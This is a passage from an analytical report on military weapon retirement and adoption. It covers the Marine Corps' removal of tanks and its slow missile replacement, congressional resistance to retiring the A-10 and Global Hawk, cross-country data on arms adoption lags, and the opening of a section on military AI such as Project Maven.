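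Meanwhile, the Corps kept closing older units. In 2023 it shut an artillery battalion in Hawaii whose Marines had fired the new missile in the 2021 exercise (Marine Corps Times, *Historic Marine artillery battalion deactivates on Hawaii*, 2023). Some of the people with the most experience of the missile therefore lost their unit more than a year before the first formal delivery.

Anti-ship missile launchers reached Okinawa, in southern Japan, in June 2026, with the second littoral regiment. According to Naval News' *U.S. Stations Marine Anti-Ship Missiles in the Western Pacific* (2026), their missiles were the first American anti-ship missiles based along the first island chain, which runs from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines. Cancian told Task & Purpose (2026) that Okinawa has some strategic value, but that in a war with China the Marines would have to move the missiles quickly to places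 closer to Taiwan or the Philippines.

The Marines need ships to do that, and the ships are the part of the plan furthest behind schedule. The Corps wanted the Navy to buy a medium landing ship that could carry a littoral unit between islands and unload it on a beach. It calculated that moving one regiment takes nine ships, but that three regiments would need 35 because some ships are always in repair or training. The Navy gave up its first design in late 2024, when shipbuilders' bids were far above the budget. It then turned to an existing design, and asked for $1.96 billion in its 2026 budget to buy the first nine ships. Until they arrive, Marines have to use other vessels, which the Corps said in 2023 would fall short in a real operation.

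This is the risk Berger had described in 2021. The Corps could close a tank battalion on its own authority, but the Navy buys the landing ships and has its own priorities, including submarines, destroyers and now perhaps battleships. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) describes the plan as essentially accepting near-term risk for long-term gain, and the near term has turned out to last at least six years.

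Replacements that already existed arrived sooner. The Corps had used a truck-mounted rocket launcher called HIMARS for years, so it needed only to buy more and train more crews. By autumn 2025 it had delivered the last of the launchers it planned to field, which gave it ten rocket batteries.

Small attack drones have taken longer to reach Marine units than early announcements suggested. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Force Design 2030 Annual Update* (2022) listed loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until they find a target and then dive into it, among the equipment that modernised infantry battalions now had. In 2025 the Corps was still planning to begin fielding its main loitering munition programme, Organic Precision Fires, in fiscal year 2026. These munitions come closest to doing what tanks did for Marine infantry, which was to destroy vehicles and strongpoints at short notice.

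### A missile battalion and a larger Corps, 2026

On 9 October 2026 the 1st Battalion of the 10th Marine Regiment, at Camp Lejeune, became the Marine Corps' first medium missile battalion. Slayton (2026) described it in *Marine Corps establishes its first medium-range missile battalion* as trading its howitzers for anti-ship missiles. The regiment will keep howitzers in another battalion, according to the Corps' own account in Seapower's *Marine Corps Battalion Redesignates as First Medium Missile Battalion* (2026). Colonel William Soucie, the regiment's commander, said the missiles would complement cannon, not replace them.

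Soucie also stressed that "the Marines and sailors in that formation are not changing". The Corps had closed its tank battalions and the artillery battalion in Hawaii, but it gave this unit a new weapon and kept its number. The British army did the same with its cavalry regiments in the 1930s.

The Corps published two larger plans in 2026. The first, *Ground Combat Element 2040*, sets out what its ground forces should be able to do by 2040. In the introduction, Lieutenant General Eric Austin, who is responsible for developing new capabilities, urges leaders to "divest from legacy platforms when their value wanes". But the Corps now also emphasises the older task of seizing and holding ground, which it says littoral regiments cannot take over from other units. It had already dropped the third littoral regiment in 2025 and kept the 4th Marine Regiment as a reinforced infantry regiment instead.

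The plan for 2040 gives artificial intelligence a later place than might be expected from a service that gave up tanks so fast. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Marine Corps Ground Combat Element 2040 Initiative* (2026) summarises the timetable:

- From 2026 to 2030 the Corps finishes the changes already under way and deals with the immediate threat from drones.
- From 2031 to 2035 it invests in AI and autonomous systems, to improve the work of headquarters and supply, and expects drone units to become critical.
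- From 2036 to 2040 it expects AI-supported command and close cooperation between Marines and machines to transform its ground forces.

The Corps is allowing itself up to fourteen years for the full change, though some AI tools will reach units sooner. Removing a weapon takes orders and transport, but this change also needs equipment that may not exist yet. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress ask which of the necessary technologies are still immature and what the Corps will do if they are not ready by 2040.

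On 1 September 2026 the Corps announced the second plan, under which it would add more than 6,500 posts over five years, a little over half the 12,000 that Berger had planned to cut. The Secretary of War (the Defense Secretary's new title) directed the increase. Military Times' *Marine Corps to add 6500 billets in force expansion* (2026) gives the target as 4 per cent more Marines by 2031 and another 1 per cent by 2032.

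The Corps is adding people to 19 existing infantry battalions and two littoral combat teams, the infantry battalions of the littoral regiments, rather than creating new battalions, according to its announcement, reprinted in Soldier Systems Daily's *Marine Corps Develops Plan to Grow Force by More Than 6,500*. The total of 21 is the number Berger chose in 2020. He had wanted infantry that was lighter and easier to move, but the battalions will gain platoons of heavy machine guns, more mortars and more precision weapons.

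| | Plan in 2020 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | None | None, and no announced plan to bring them back |
| Cannon batteries | Cut from 21 to 5 | The Corps revised the number, but is still converting artillery units to missiles |
| Infantry battalions | Cut from 24 to 21 | 21, counting the two littoral combat teams |
| Marines in each battalion | Initially 735 | 811 from 2023, with more to come |
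| Bridging | Close all bridging companies | Bridging and mine-clearing teams return inside existing units |
| Littoral regiments | Three | Two |
| Total strength | 12,000 fewer by 2030 | Over 6,500 more posts by 2031 |

The growth plan reverses part of the cut in people but very little of the cut in heavy weapons. The published list includes no tanks or new cannon batteries, but it covers fewer than half of the plan's 64 initiatives, so the unpublished ones could include some. The Corps is restoring bridging with new equipment but without the old companies. It is also rebuilding some of the infantry regiments' supply and maintenance support, which it had reduced.

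Many of the other posts are for new kinds of work. Each of the Corps' three large field commands will gain a company for robots and autonomous systems. The Corps will open a second school for small-drone operators and is making software, data and AI work a permanent specialism. The new specialism is a step towards the kind of promotion path that Rosen thought lasting change required.

*Growing Marines* (2026), published in June by Compass Points, a forum where critics of Force Design write, welcomed the prospect of a larger Corps but complained that it had cut "too much air, armor, artillery" over seven years. The critics have got back some of the people they wanted but not the tanks, and each year without crews, instructors and repair units makes bringing tanks back more expensive.

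### Two intervals

The Marine Corps took 14 months from decision to last retirement, or 22 months counting from Berger's guidance of July 2019. The horse and the battleship took far longer. Counting until the last tank left the Corps' ships would add some years, but those tanks had no Marine units to use them.

The time from decision to working replacement is harder to fix, because the tank had no single successor.

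| Event | Date | Time since March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Last active-duty tank battalion closes | May 2021 | 14 months |
| First littoral regiment ready for limited use | December 2023 | 3 years 9 months |
| That regiment formally receives its anti-ship missiles | November 2024 | 4 years 8 months |
| Missiles based on Okinawa | June 2026 | 6 years 3 months |
| First missile battalion | October 2026 | 6 years 7 months |
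| Missile batteries at full strength | Fiscal year 2033 (planned) | About 13 years |

November 2024 is the best date for the first working replacement, because the regiment could not do the job the Corps had created it for until it had its missiles. Measured to that date, replacing the tanks took four times as long as removing them, and the Corps spent about three and a half years with neither tanks nor the new missiles in a front-line unit. If the missiles are of little use until the Marines can move them between islands, the Corps still has no working replacement, because the landing ships have not arrived.

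Marine infantry still rely on the Army for tank support, when the Army has tanks close enough to send.

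## Budget records: retirements that Congress blocked or delayed

Congress let the Marine Corps give up its tanks, but it has blocked or delayed many other retirements. Few historians have written about these cases, partly because most are still going on. Budget requests, defence acts and audits show when a service first asked to retire a platform, how much of the request Congress allowed, and what the delay cost.

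### The A-10 attack aircraft

The Air Force bought 713 A-10s between 1975 and 1984, mainly to destroy Soviet tanks. It began looking for a replacement in 1984 because it doubted that the A-10 would survive the Soviet air defences it expected in the 1990s. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Proposed Retirement of A-10 Aircraft* (2015), the Air Force recommended a modified F-16 in 1986, but the Soviet Union collapsed before the Air Force had completed its plans. The collapse removed both the worst threat to the A-10 and its main targets. The Air Force sent more than 250 of its oldest A-10s to storage in 1991 and 1992 and later upgraded the others.

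The Air Force's dispute with Congress over the A-10 began over money. In its 2014 budget request, the service still planned to keep all 283 remaining A-10s until at least 2035, but its budgets then turned out smaller than it had expected. In September 2013 its chief of staff, General Mark Welsh, suggested giving up single-mission aircraft where others could do the job "reasonably well", and early in 2014 the service formally asked to retire the whole fleet. Many of the details below come from GAO's *Force Structure* (2016), an audit that Congress ordered in response.

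| Budget year | What the Air Force proposed | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Retire every A-10 by 2019 | Banned it, but let up to 36 aircraft move to backup status |
| 2016 | Retire every A-10 by 2019 | Banned it |
| 2017 | Retire every A-10 by 2022 | Banned it until the Air Force met certain conditions |
| 2026 | Retire the remaining 162 within the year | Set a minimum of 103 until 30 September 2026 |
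| 2027 | Keep about 54 into 2030 | A House committee backed the 2030 date in June 2026 |

The Air Force changed its position between its third and fourth requests. According to a GAO follow-up, an internal study in 2016 concluded that the A-10 should stay in service into the 2030s. A 2019 study recommended 62 fighter squadrons, including the A-10s, instead of 55. Congress later allowed some cuts, which reduced the fleet to 162. Encouraged by this, the Air Force asked in 2025 to retire all the remaining A-10s at once.

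The A-10 then fought in the 2026 war with Iran, which the US military called Operation Epic Fury. Newdick (2026), in *Once An A-10 Defender, Senator Now Says It May Be Time*, attributes the current plan for three squadrons to both Congress and the aircraft's heavy use in that war.

The Air Force still has A-10s, but it has closed their maintenance depot in Utah, and the last class of new A-10 pilots graduated in April 2026. The last A-10 at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada left on 22 September, after five decades there (Stassis, 2026, *Nellis Air Force Base says goodbye to last A-10 Thunderbolt II*). *The BRRRRT Act would keep more Warthogs flying* (Scanlon, 2026) describes a House bill from July that would raise the minimum to 126 aircraft and make the Air Force rebuild the depot, the pilot training and the weapons course. Congress can easily count aircraft, but a service that wants to retire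 them can still let the skills needed to fly and maintain them lapse.

If the present plan holds, the last aircraft will retire about 16 years after the first formal request. Congress did not cause all of that delay, since for several of those years the Air Force's own studies favoured keeping the aircraft.

### The Global Hawk drone

The RQ-4 Global Hawk is a large uncrewed aircraft that takes pictures and gathers signals from high altitude. The Air Force has bought several versions, called blocks, and has tried to retire them at different times.

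1. Early in 2012 the Pentagon proposed to end the Block 30, which it had bought to replace the U-2, a crewed spy plane from the 1950s. Ash Carter, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, said the drone had "priced itself out of" its mission, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, so the U-2 would stay.
2. That May the Senate's defence committee agreed and wanted to spend $545 million of unused Global Hawk money on other things. The House refused, and its view won. The act for 2013 forbade any spending on retirement and required the Air Force to keep every Block 30 working until the end of 2014.
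3. In 2014 the Air Force reversed its position and proposed to retire the U-2 and keep the Global Hawk.
4. For 2021 Congress let the service retire its four Block 20s. The Air Force then asked to drop its 20 Block 30s, according to Defense Daily's *Air Force Weighs Planned Global Hawk Block 40 Retirements and Replacement Fielding*, and retired them in 2022.
5. The act for 2026 extended a ban on cutting the remaining fleet, the Block 40s, until 30 September 2030.

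Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) describes this as more than a decade in which the appropriations committees blocked the Air Force because its replacement plans did not satisfy them. That summary is fair, though Congress was not the only cause, and the length of the delay depends on the version. The Air Force retired the Block 30 about ten years after first asking to. The Block 40, which that first request did not cover, will have stayed in service for at least 18 years after it.

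Attachment to tradition explains little of the resistance to retiring the Global Hawk, which has no cockpit and no old regiment to defend it. Drones can still become legacy platforms with defenders in Congress. In September 2026 lawmakers were considering a bill to halt the retirement of the MQ-9 Reaper, the Air Force's main armed drone, despite heavy losses. Stassis (2026) reported in *Heavy losses of MQ-9 Reaper to factor in future plans to divest* that Congress had to weigh the aircraft's usefulness against the risk that its replacement would cost too much.

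### How Congress keeps a platform in service

The bans on spending are often broad. The appropriations act for 2015 forbade the Pentagon to use its money to retire, transfer or store any A-10, to prepare to do so, or to disband the units that flew it. Congress also has less direct methods, and the defence act for 2026 used several of them:

- **A rising minimum.** The Air Force must increase its fleet of refuelling tankers from 466 to 502 by 2029. This effectively stops it retiring old KC-135 tankers, some of which date from the 1950s.
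- **A quota.** In 2023 the Air Force planned to cut its F-15E fighters by about half. Congress first capped the cuts at 68 aircraft up to 2029, then lowered the cap to 51 and allowed none in 2026.
- **A condition.** The fleet of E-3 radar aircraft could not fall below 16 in 2026 unless the Air Force showed how it would cover the mission or had enough of the E-7s meant to replace them, according to FLYING's *A-10, Other Legacy Aircraft Provided New Lifeline*.

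The Pentagon had asked to cancel the E-7 in the same budget. Sixteen retired four-star generals, six of them former Air Force chiefs of staff, objected to the cancellation and to cuts in F-35 purchases (Air Force Times, *Some A-10 Warthogs may dodge retirement under proposed Senate bill*, 2025). Congress then barred the closure of the E-7 production line. The retired Marine generals, who campaigned after the Marines had already given up their tanks, had less success.

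One reason members of Congress oppose retirements is to protect local jobs. Steckler cites the Littoral Combat Ship, a small, fast warship with a long record of technical faults and cost overruns, which members of both parties defended for years because it supported thousands of manufacturing jobs. The sponsors of the July bill on the A-10 include members from Georgia and Missouri, which have the last two A-10 bases, and its author represents Arizona, which is losing its A-10s.

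Senator Joni Ernst fought to keep the A-10 even though her state, Iowa, had no A-10 base. She says the aircraft protected special forces on the ground and nothing was ready to replace it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) had similar doubts, finding in 2016 that the Air Force had not worked out what it would lose by retiring the A-10. GAO noted a similar problem in the Navy, which Defense One's *Air Force, Pentagon Have More Work to Do Before Ditching the A-10* (2016) identified as the plan to take seven cruisers out of service. The Navy did require anyone proposing to retire a ship early to describe the gap this would leave and how to fill it. GAO urged the Pentagon to set such a rule for all the services, and the Pentagon declined. In a later audit of a plan to retire older F-22 fighters, GAO again asked for better documentation, and the Air Force disagreed.

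Nobody has measured well how much it costs to keep a fleet. Congress added $337 million to operate the A-10 in 2015. The Air Force estimated that retiring it would save $4.2 billion over five years, but auditors thought the true figure could be higher or lower, according to Stars and Stripes' *GAO questions Air Force's cost savings claims from retiring A-10* (2015). Savings could be lower because other aircraft would have to fly more and wear out sooner, or higher because the estimate left out future upgrades to the A-10. The ban on retiring the A-10 also forced the Air Force to keep buying new wings for aircraft it wanted to scrap, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A-10 Rewinging Continues*.

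The scarcest resource was probably people. The Air Force argued that the F-35 would enter service late unless the A-10's mechanics were moved to it. Keeping an old weapon can therefore delay its successor even when Congress pays the old weapon's running costs in full.

### The Army's 2025 plan

The Army tried to move faster in 2025. On 1 May, Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll and General Randy George, the chief of staff, announced a transformation plan in a letter to soldiers. The Army would stop buying the older AH-64D model of the Apache attack helicopter, along with Humvees, the newer Joint Light Tactical Vehicle and the Gray Eagle, a drone similar to the Reaper. It would also remove a squadron of attack and scout aircraft from each active-duty aviation brigade. In June it cancelled the M10 Booker, a new light tank that had barely reached its first unit.

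Most of these cuts ended purchases rather than removing equipment. A service can stop buying a vehicle without closing any units, so the order takes effect quickly, but the vehicles already in service may last for decades. The Army still owns a very large number of Humvees.

Congress did intervene where the plan threatened aircraft in service. The House Armed Services Committee lists the Gray Eagle among the aircraft that the 2026 act protects from retirement, though the ban covers only some Gray Eagles.

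The Army's clearest recent removal is the Shadow, a smaller reconnaissance drone, and Congress did little to prolong its service. The Army began pairing Shadows with Apache helicopters in 2014. Steckler, who served in one of the paired units, reports that some of them went to war without their Shadows because better drones were available. The Army was still publishing papers in favour of the pairing in 2024, months after announcing its end, and kept it until 2025. That delay of about eleven years was roughly as long as the one over the Block 30 Global Hawk. Steckler says that officers won promotion by persisting and reporting success, and that junior leaders had no good way to report failure.

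### How many requests succeed

Neither the Pentagon nor Congress appears to publish a count of how many requested retirements go through. A partial count is possible for 2026, when the Air Force asked to retire 183 A-10s and F-15Es and Congress allowed 59, about a third. But the full plan covered 340 aircraft, according to the defence news site Zona Militar, and the others attracted far less attention. For 2022, Congress let the Air Force retire most of the roughly 200 aircraft it had asked to retire, including the Block 30 Global Hawks, and refused mainly the A-10s. A success rate based on the disputes that reach the news is therefore probably too low.

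A request to retire a platform also does not prove that the service thinks it is obsolete. In 2014 the Air Force said publicly that it would rather keep the A-10 and was giving it up only to save money. In such cases, the delay counted from the first request reflects a budget dispute as much as reluctance to change.

These records also come from one country over little more than a decade. Congress has unusual power over equipment, so the delays are a poor guide to countries where ministers can retire a weapon without asking the legislature. The United States fought no opponent of similar strength in this period, and such a war might have settled some of the arguments. The A-10, the Block 40 Global Hawk, the Gray Eagle and the Reaper are all still flying, so their records show only the minimum length of each delay. The rules for the current year were also unsettled in mid-November 2026, when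 the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a draft.

### Was Congress right to be cautious?

The strongest evidence that Congress was right to keep the A-10 comes from the war with Iran. A-10s attacked Iranian fast boats and supported the rescue of two F-15E crew members whom Iran had shot down. In 2016, GAO had listed both kinds of mission among the A-10's roles and warned in particular that the Air Force had not decided what, if anything, would replace it in escorting rescue helicopters. A 2015 Air Force assessment had found that F-15E and F-16 crews could not train for that task in addition to their existing ones.

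The promised replacements were also slow. The Air Force said in 2016 that F-35 squadrons would replace A-10 squadrons one for one, but its schedule showed eight A-10 squadrons leaving within five years and only six F-35 squadrons arriving. The Marine Corps waited years for replacement missiles after giving up its tanks.

The Air Force still has a reasonable case for retiring the A-10. A-10s flew only 19 per cent of the missions supporting ground troops in Iraq and Afghanistan between 2006 and October 2013, while F-16s flew 33 per cent, so other aircraft could fly many of these missions. Newdick, who thinks the A-10 is still useful, accepts that it would be vulnerable against a sophisticated opponent. If the Air Force had retired its A-10s in 2019, it would have had seven years to train other crews before the 2026 rescue, so the A-10's success there doesn't show how the rescue would have gone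 without it.

Ernst has since changed her mind. In December 2026, weeks before leaving the Senate, she said that "maybe now we are beyond the use of the A-10" and suggested passing the aircraft to foreign partners.

Others in Congress hope that new technology will prolong the A-10's life. *What if the A-10 had AI & electronic-warfare gear?* (Novelly, 2026) reported that House members were wondering whether new missions could keep the aircraft useful. *House panel backs A-10 Warthog through 2030, eyes autonomous successors* (Scanlon, 2026) reported that the committee that backed the 2030 date was also looking at autonomous aircraft as replacements. AI could therefore give Congress both a reason to keep an old aircraft and a way to replace it.

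## Cross-country data on how fast new weapons spread

Data on the adoption of new weapons cover almost every state over two centuries, unlike the American budget records, so researchers can estimate how war, wealth and rivalry relate to the speed of adoption. The data record when a weapon arrived in each country, but not when the weapon it replaced left service.

### What counts as adoption

Hariri and Wingender built the broadest cross-country record of how weapons spread for the Correlates of War Project, an academic collection of data on states and their wars. *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023*, published in April 2026, covers 31 technologies in eight categories, from small arms to ballistic missiles. The estimates below come from their 2025 draft, *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023*, which covered 29 technologies in seven categories, so the published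 estimates may differ somewhat.

In the data, a country "uses" a technology once its armed forces or another branch of government, such as the police, have it as part of their equipment. Experimental prototypes and manufacturers' samples do not count. The country "adopts" the technology in the first year of use. The data do not show how many weapons a country had, because sources from before the twentieth century rarely give quantities.

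Hariri and Wingender drew on about 500 sources, including old intelligence reports, arms makers' sales registers and newspaper articles. For 95.5 per cent of the 5,320 combinations of state and technology, they know either the year of adoption or that it fell outside the period they cover. For the rest, they have only a range of years.

### The S-shaped curve

The share of countries that have adopted a weapon usually follows an S-shaped curve over time. A few countries adopt it early, most others follow fairly quickly once it has proved effective, and some lag far behind.

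The breech-loading rifle, which soldiers load from the rear, spread slowly until wars tested it in a way that armies can't in peacetime. Soldiers could fire it three to five times as fast as a muzzle-loading rifle and could reload it lying down. Prussia formally accepted one in 1841 and issued it to troops from 1848. For more than fifteen years, only a few of Prussia's allies copied it. Then Prussia defeated Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866, and by 1870 only a few states were still without breech-loaders.

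This history makes the length of the delay hard to interpret. A country that adopted the rifle in 1868 did so 20 years after the first Prussian soldiers received it, but only two years after Prussia defeated Austria. Whether that country was slow depends on whether its officers could have known earlier that the rifle was better.

Armed drones may be following the same curve. The United States introduced the first, the Predator, in 1995. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), African countries received roughly two military drones or batches of drones a year from 1995 to 2019, but nearly 13 a year from January 2020 to September 2023. Many of the later deliveries were Turkish armed drones. The United States had rarely exported its own, so the increase came partly from new sellers. A country may therefore adopt a weapon late because nobody would sell it one earlier.

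Rifles reached nearly every state within fifty years, but modern artillery, tanks and jet fighters did not. Hariri and Wingender suggest cost is one reason, which fits Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory. Some small countries have chosen to rely on allies or on their remoteness.

### Adoption lags

An adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's first adoption anywhere and its adoption by a given country. For example, in 1898 France became the first country to adopt a field gun with an effective recoil mechanism, which absorbs the kick of each shot so that the crew doesn't have to re-aim. Germany followed in 1904, so its lag was six years.

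The leading states (the countries of Western Europe, Russia and the United States) adopted new weapons an average of five to ten years after the first user. Their averages are above zero because no country was always first, and even a leading power usually took some years to field a weapon that a rival had introduced. Britain used the first tanks, Germany the first assault rifle and the United States the first dedicated attack helicopter.

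The averages for other countries are less certain, because many had not adopted some of the weapons when the data were collected. These cases are censored, meaning that only a minimum lag is known. The United States introduced the Apache, the first attack helicopter of its generation, in 1986, so a country that still had nothing comparable in 2023 had waited at least 37 years. For a map of average lags, Hariri and Wingender assigned 50 years to every such case. This is a reasonable way to avoid making the slowest countries look faster than they are, but it means their averages depend partly on an assumption.

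### War, neighbours and wealth

Hariri and Wingender then asked what kinds of country adopt weapons sooner. They used a regression, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome varies with several factors at once. In simplified form, their equation is:

lag = country's baseline + technology's baseline − (years saved × factor) + unexplained remainder

The technology's baseline accounts for weapons that spread slowly everywhere, for example because they are expensive, and the country's baseline accounts for countries that are always quick or always slow to adopt. Each factor is either present (1) or absent (0), so its estimate is how many years earlier adoption happens when the factor is present.

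The table gives these estimates in years. An asterisk marks statistically significant estimates, which are larger than chance alone would be likely to produce.

| Factor | Considered alone | With the other four factors | With country baselines as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country was at war within ten years of the weapon's first appearance | 4.67* | 2.80* | 2.49* |
| A neighbour adopted the weapon within those ten years | 7.01* | 3.86* | 3.20* |
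| Above-median material strength (population, industry, military) | 7.31* | 4.68* | 1.09 |
| Above-median income per person | 6.31* | 4.45* | −0.34 |
| Democracy | 4.45* | 1.28 | −0.19 |

The estimates in the first column are large partly because the factors are correlated. Rich countries, for example, tend to be strong and to have well-armed neighbours. The last column compares each country only with itself, showing whether it adopted the weapons that appeared around the time of one of its wars sooner than it adopted others. Wealth and strength drop out of that column because countries' rankings on them change little over time, so their absence doesn't mean they are unimportant.

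By the last column's estimate, a country that would otherwise have taken 12 years to adopt a weapon would take about nine and a half if it fought a war in the first decade. The margin of error is wide, from less than one year saved to more than four. For a neighbour's adoption, the range is from about one and a half years saved to almost five.

That effect is modest compared with the sudden wartime changes in the case histories, but the two kinds of evidence measure different events. The regression covers when a country first acquires a weapon, while Rosen's argument that wartime change is slow was about how forces learn to use one. The war factor is also crude, since it treats a distant campaign the same as a fight for survival and leaves out civil wars.

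These associations may not be causal. A war counts if it happened at any time in the first ten years, so some countries may have adopted the weapon before their war began. A government planning a war may also buy new weapons first, and it has good reason to. In Hariri and Wingender's analysis of 103 wars between states, attackers with more advanced weapons than their targets won 89 per cent of the time, while attackers with less advanced weapons won half the time.

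The finding about neighbours has similar problems. Neighbouring countries often belong to the same alliance, buy from the same firms and face the same enemy, so they may adopt a weapon at about the same time without reacting to each other. Hariri and Wingender count two states as neighbours if they share a land border or lie within 24 miles of each other by sea. The United States and China are not neighbours by this rule, so the estimate leaves out the rivalry that drove the Marine Corps to give up its tanks.

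The regression also omits every country that never adopted the weapon. Those countries were probably mostly at peace and far from well-armed neighbours, in which case the true differences are larger than the estimates.

In a later draft, Hariri and Wingender call the five factors "determinants" of adoption, but their table's title, "basic correlates", is the safer description. It is still plausible, as they argue, that a country buys new weapons because it cannot be sure a neighbour's are only for defence.

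### Competition among the great powers

In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad looked for the same kind of pressure worldwide. They studied twenty important technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2009, and asked why adoption was fast across many countries and technologies in some periods and slow in others.

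Milner and Solstad argue that existing industries and workers stand to lose from new technology and press governments to block it. A government that feels safe may give in, but one that fears a stronger rival has more to lose from backwardness and so has more reason to overrule the objectors. Stalin made this argument openly in 1931, warning that the Soviet Union was 50 to 100 years behind and had ten years to catch up. Milner and Solstad expected this fear to be greatest when several states are close in power, and they found that countries did adopt technology faster when power was less concentrated.

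This is close to Posen's account of frightened civilian leaders overruling their officers, applied to whole economies. The theory explains why adoption speeds up everywhere at once, but Milner and Solstad do not claim it explains why one country adopts weapons faster than another.

The dataset has more than 90,000 observations, but that number overstates the strength of the evidence. There is only one international system at a time, and its balance of power has changed substantially only a handful of times since 1820. This makes the effect of competition hard to separate from the effects of other things that changed in the same years, such as trade or the cost of shipping.

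### Navies and merchants

Hariri and Wingender point to cases in which armed forces moved faster than business, despite their reputation for being slower. Navies replaced sail with steam much sooner than merchant fleets did. Hariri and Wingender give fuller figures for copper sheathing, the thin plates that protected wooden hulls from weed and wood-boring shipworm.

The British Navy Board first ordered copper sheathing for large warships in 1779, and by 1786 the whole Royal Navy was coppered. That year only 275 of 8,433 British merchant ships, about 3 per cent, had copper sheathing, according to *The Marketing of Copper*, a study of the Cornish copper trade. The merchant share was still 18 per cent in 1816.

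Hariri and Wingender attribute the difference to organisation, since one navy board can order copper for every ship while thousands of shipowners decide separately. The war also gave the Navy a reason to hurry. Talbott explains in *Coppering the Fleet* that France and Spain together had more warships than Britain, and that the Navy hoped faster, cleaner ships would make up for the smaller number. For several months, the royal dockyards put coppering ahead of all other work. Most of the large warships had copper by late 1780, and most of the fleet did by the end of 1781.

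The Navy was slower if the count starts in 1761, when it tried copper on the frigate Alarm, 18 years before the order. Carrying out the order was easy in one important respect, because no officer lost a command. Copper went onto existing ships with existing crews, as a new rifle goes to existing soldiers.

Coppering ships so quickly also caused problems, because copper makes iron corrode in seawater and iron bolts held the ships together. In September 1782 four large warships sank in a storm on the Grand Banks off Newfoundland, and 3,500 men died. Some people blamed the bolts. According to a chronology from the Naval Marine Archive, the Navy decided in 1786 to replace all its iron fastenings, after it had already coppered hundreds of ships.

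The merchant figure covers trades that adopted copper at very different rates. *Copper sheathing and the British slave trade* (Solar and Rönnbäck, 2015) found that few slave ships lacked copper by the 1790s. Copper made them about a sixth faster and roughly halved the number of captives who died on the crossing, so owners may have recovered the cost in a single voyage. *Protecting ships against shipworms and fouling during the Industrial Revolution era* found that metal sheathing also became almost universal in the East India and Caribbean trades, and spread later in the Mediterranean and North Atlantic. Where copper paid, private owners adopted it about as thoroughly as the Navy, though generally some years later. The difference between the Navy and the merchant fleet is therefore partly that the Navy badly needed copper and many shipowners did not.

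Hariri and Wingender (2023), in *Jumping the Gun*, found that military technologies spread from Western Europe and the United States to the rest of the world faster than economic development did. Steel artillery, for example, reached distant countries much sooner than the factory process for making cheap steel, according to *The Perils of Modern Arms*, their summary of the research. A government could buy the guns abroad without building a steel industry, and rulers valued them partly for use against their own people.

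Not all the evidence suggests that military technology spreads faster than civilian technology. *The Diffusion of Military Technology* (Schmid 2017) compared patents held by defence organisations with civilian ones and found no difference in how fast the technologies spread. However, patents track how ideas spread among inventors, and a government can buy a foreign gun without learning how to make it. Schmid's result is therefore compatible with the faster spread of weapons if armed forces are quick to buy finished equipment but their suppliers are no quicker than other firms to pick up new ideas.

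### Shorter lags for civilian technology

Hariri and Wingender's averages combine weapons from the 1830s with weapons from the 1980s, so they do not show whether armed forces have become faster at adopting new weapons. Evidence on civilian technologies suggests that countries have become faster at adopting those.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, covers 31 civilian technologies in 139 countries. The estimated adoption lag averaged 41 years overall, but fell from 50 years for pre-1950 technologies to 15 years for post-2000 technologies.

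Some of that fall in lags may come from the method. Nobody can yet have observed a 50-year lag for a technology invented in 2005, so the slowest countries may be missing from the figures. The fall is large enough that some of it is probably real, especially for digital products that spread over existing networks.

The 41-year figure also cannot be fairly compared with the five to ten years for weapons. It covers poor countries as well as leading ones, and Fink and colleagues estimate it from how the use of a technology grows over time, whereas Hariri and Wingender look up the year a country first had the weapon.

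Fink and colleagues also measured how much countries use a technology after adopting it. The gap in use between countries has widened for older technologies and shows signs of narrowing only for those from after 2000. Developing economies use the average technology 53 per cent as intensively as advanced ones. A similar gap probably exists between armed forces, but the arms data would not show it because they count a country with one squadron of modern fighters and a country with fifty equally as adopters.

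### What the data leave out

The main limit of the data for studying abandonment is that they count an old weapon as superseded once a country starts to use a better one. The United States introduced the first fifth-generation fighter, the F-22, in 2005, so its fourth-generation fighters count as superseded from that year. Twenty years later, Congress refused to let the Air Force retire one of those fourth-generation models, the F-15E.

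None of the three abandonments described in the case histories appears in the data:

- Horse cavalry is missing because a horse is not a weapon under their definition.
- Battleships are missing because Hariri and Wingender left out naval weapons, which landlocked countries do not need.
- The Marine Corps' tanks are missing because the data describe whole countries, and the US Army still has tanks.

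The coding also ignores cases in which a country gives up a weapon without replacing it. Costa Rica disbanded its army in 1949 and kept only the small arms its police used, but the data do not show this.

The five-to-ten-year lag is therefore the time between one country's first use of a weapon and another's. The cavalry and battleship delays cover the time from first use to later stages within one country, and a forecast of abandonment needs both measures.

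The list of weapons is also biased, because Hariri and Wingender included an improvement only if it had come into widespread use. That makes sense for a study of how weapons spread, but it means that every weapon in the data succeeded, and it leaves out weapons that many armies tried and dropped.

Lists of cases from the academic literature do not solve the problem. Scholars disagree about what counts as a military innovation, so one may include a case that another calls an adaptation of existing equipment, and they have studied prominent cases the most. An average adoption lag would leave out vehicles that never entered service, such as those of the US Army's Future Combat Systems, so a forecaster who applies it to a new technology is assuming that the technology will work.

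## How far armed forces have adopted AI so far

By the standard Hariri and Wingender use in their data, the United States adopted military AI years ago, but the adoption date would not show whether AI has displaced anything. By late 2026 the US armed forces had put AI software into many headquarters and offices. Units had received far fewer of the machines that might replace crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft. The software spread quickly for much the same reason new rifles once did. It went to people who already did the work, and no branch lost its units.

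### Maven, from experiment to standard equipment

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, illustrates the problem with a 2022 estimate from the commercial satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's pictures. Google helped with Maven at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took its place.

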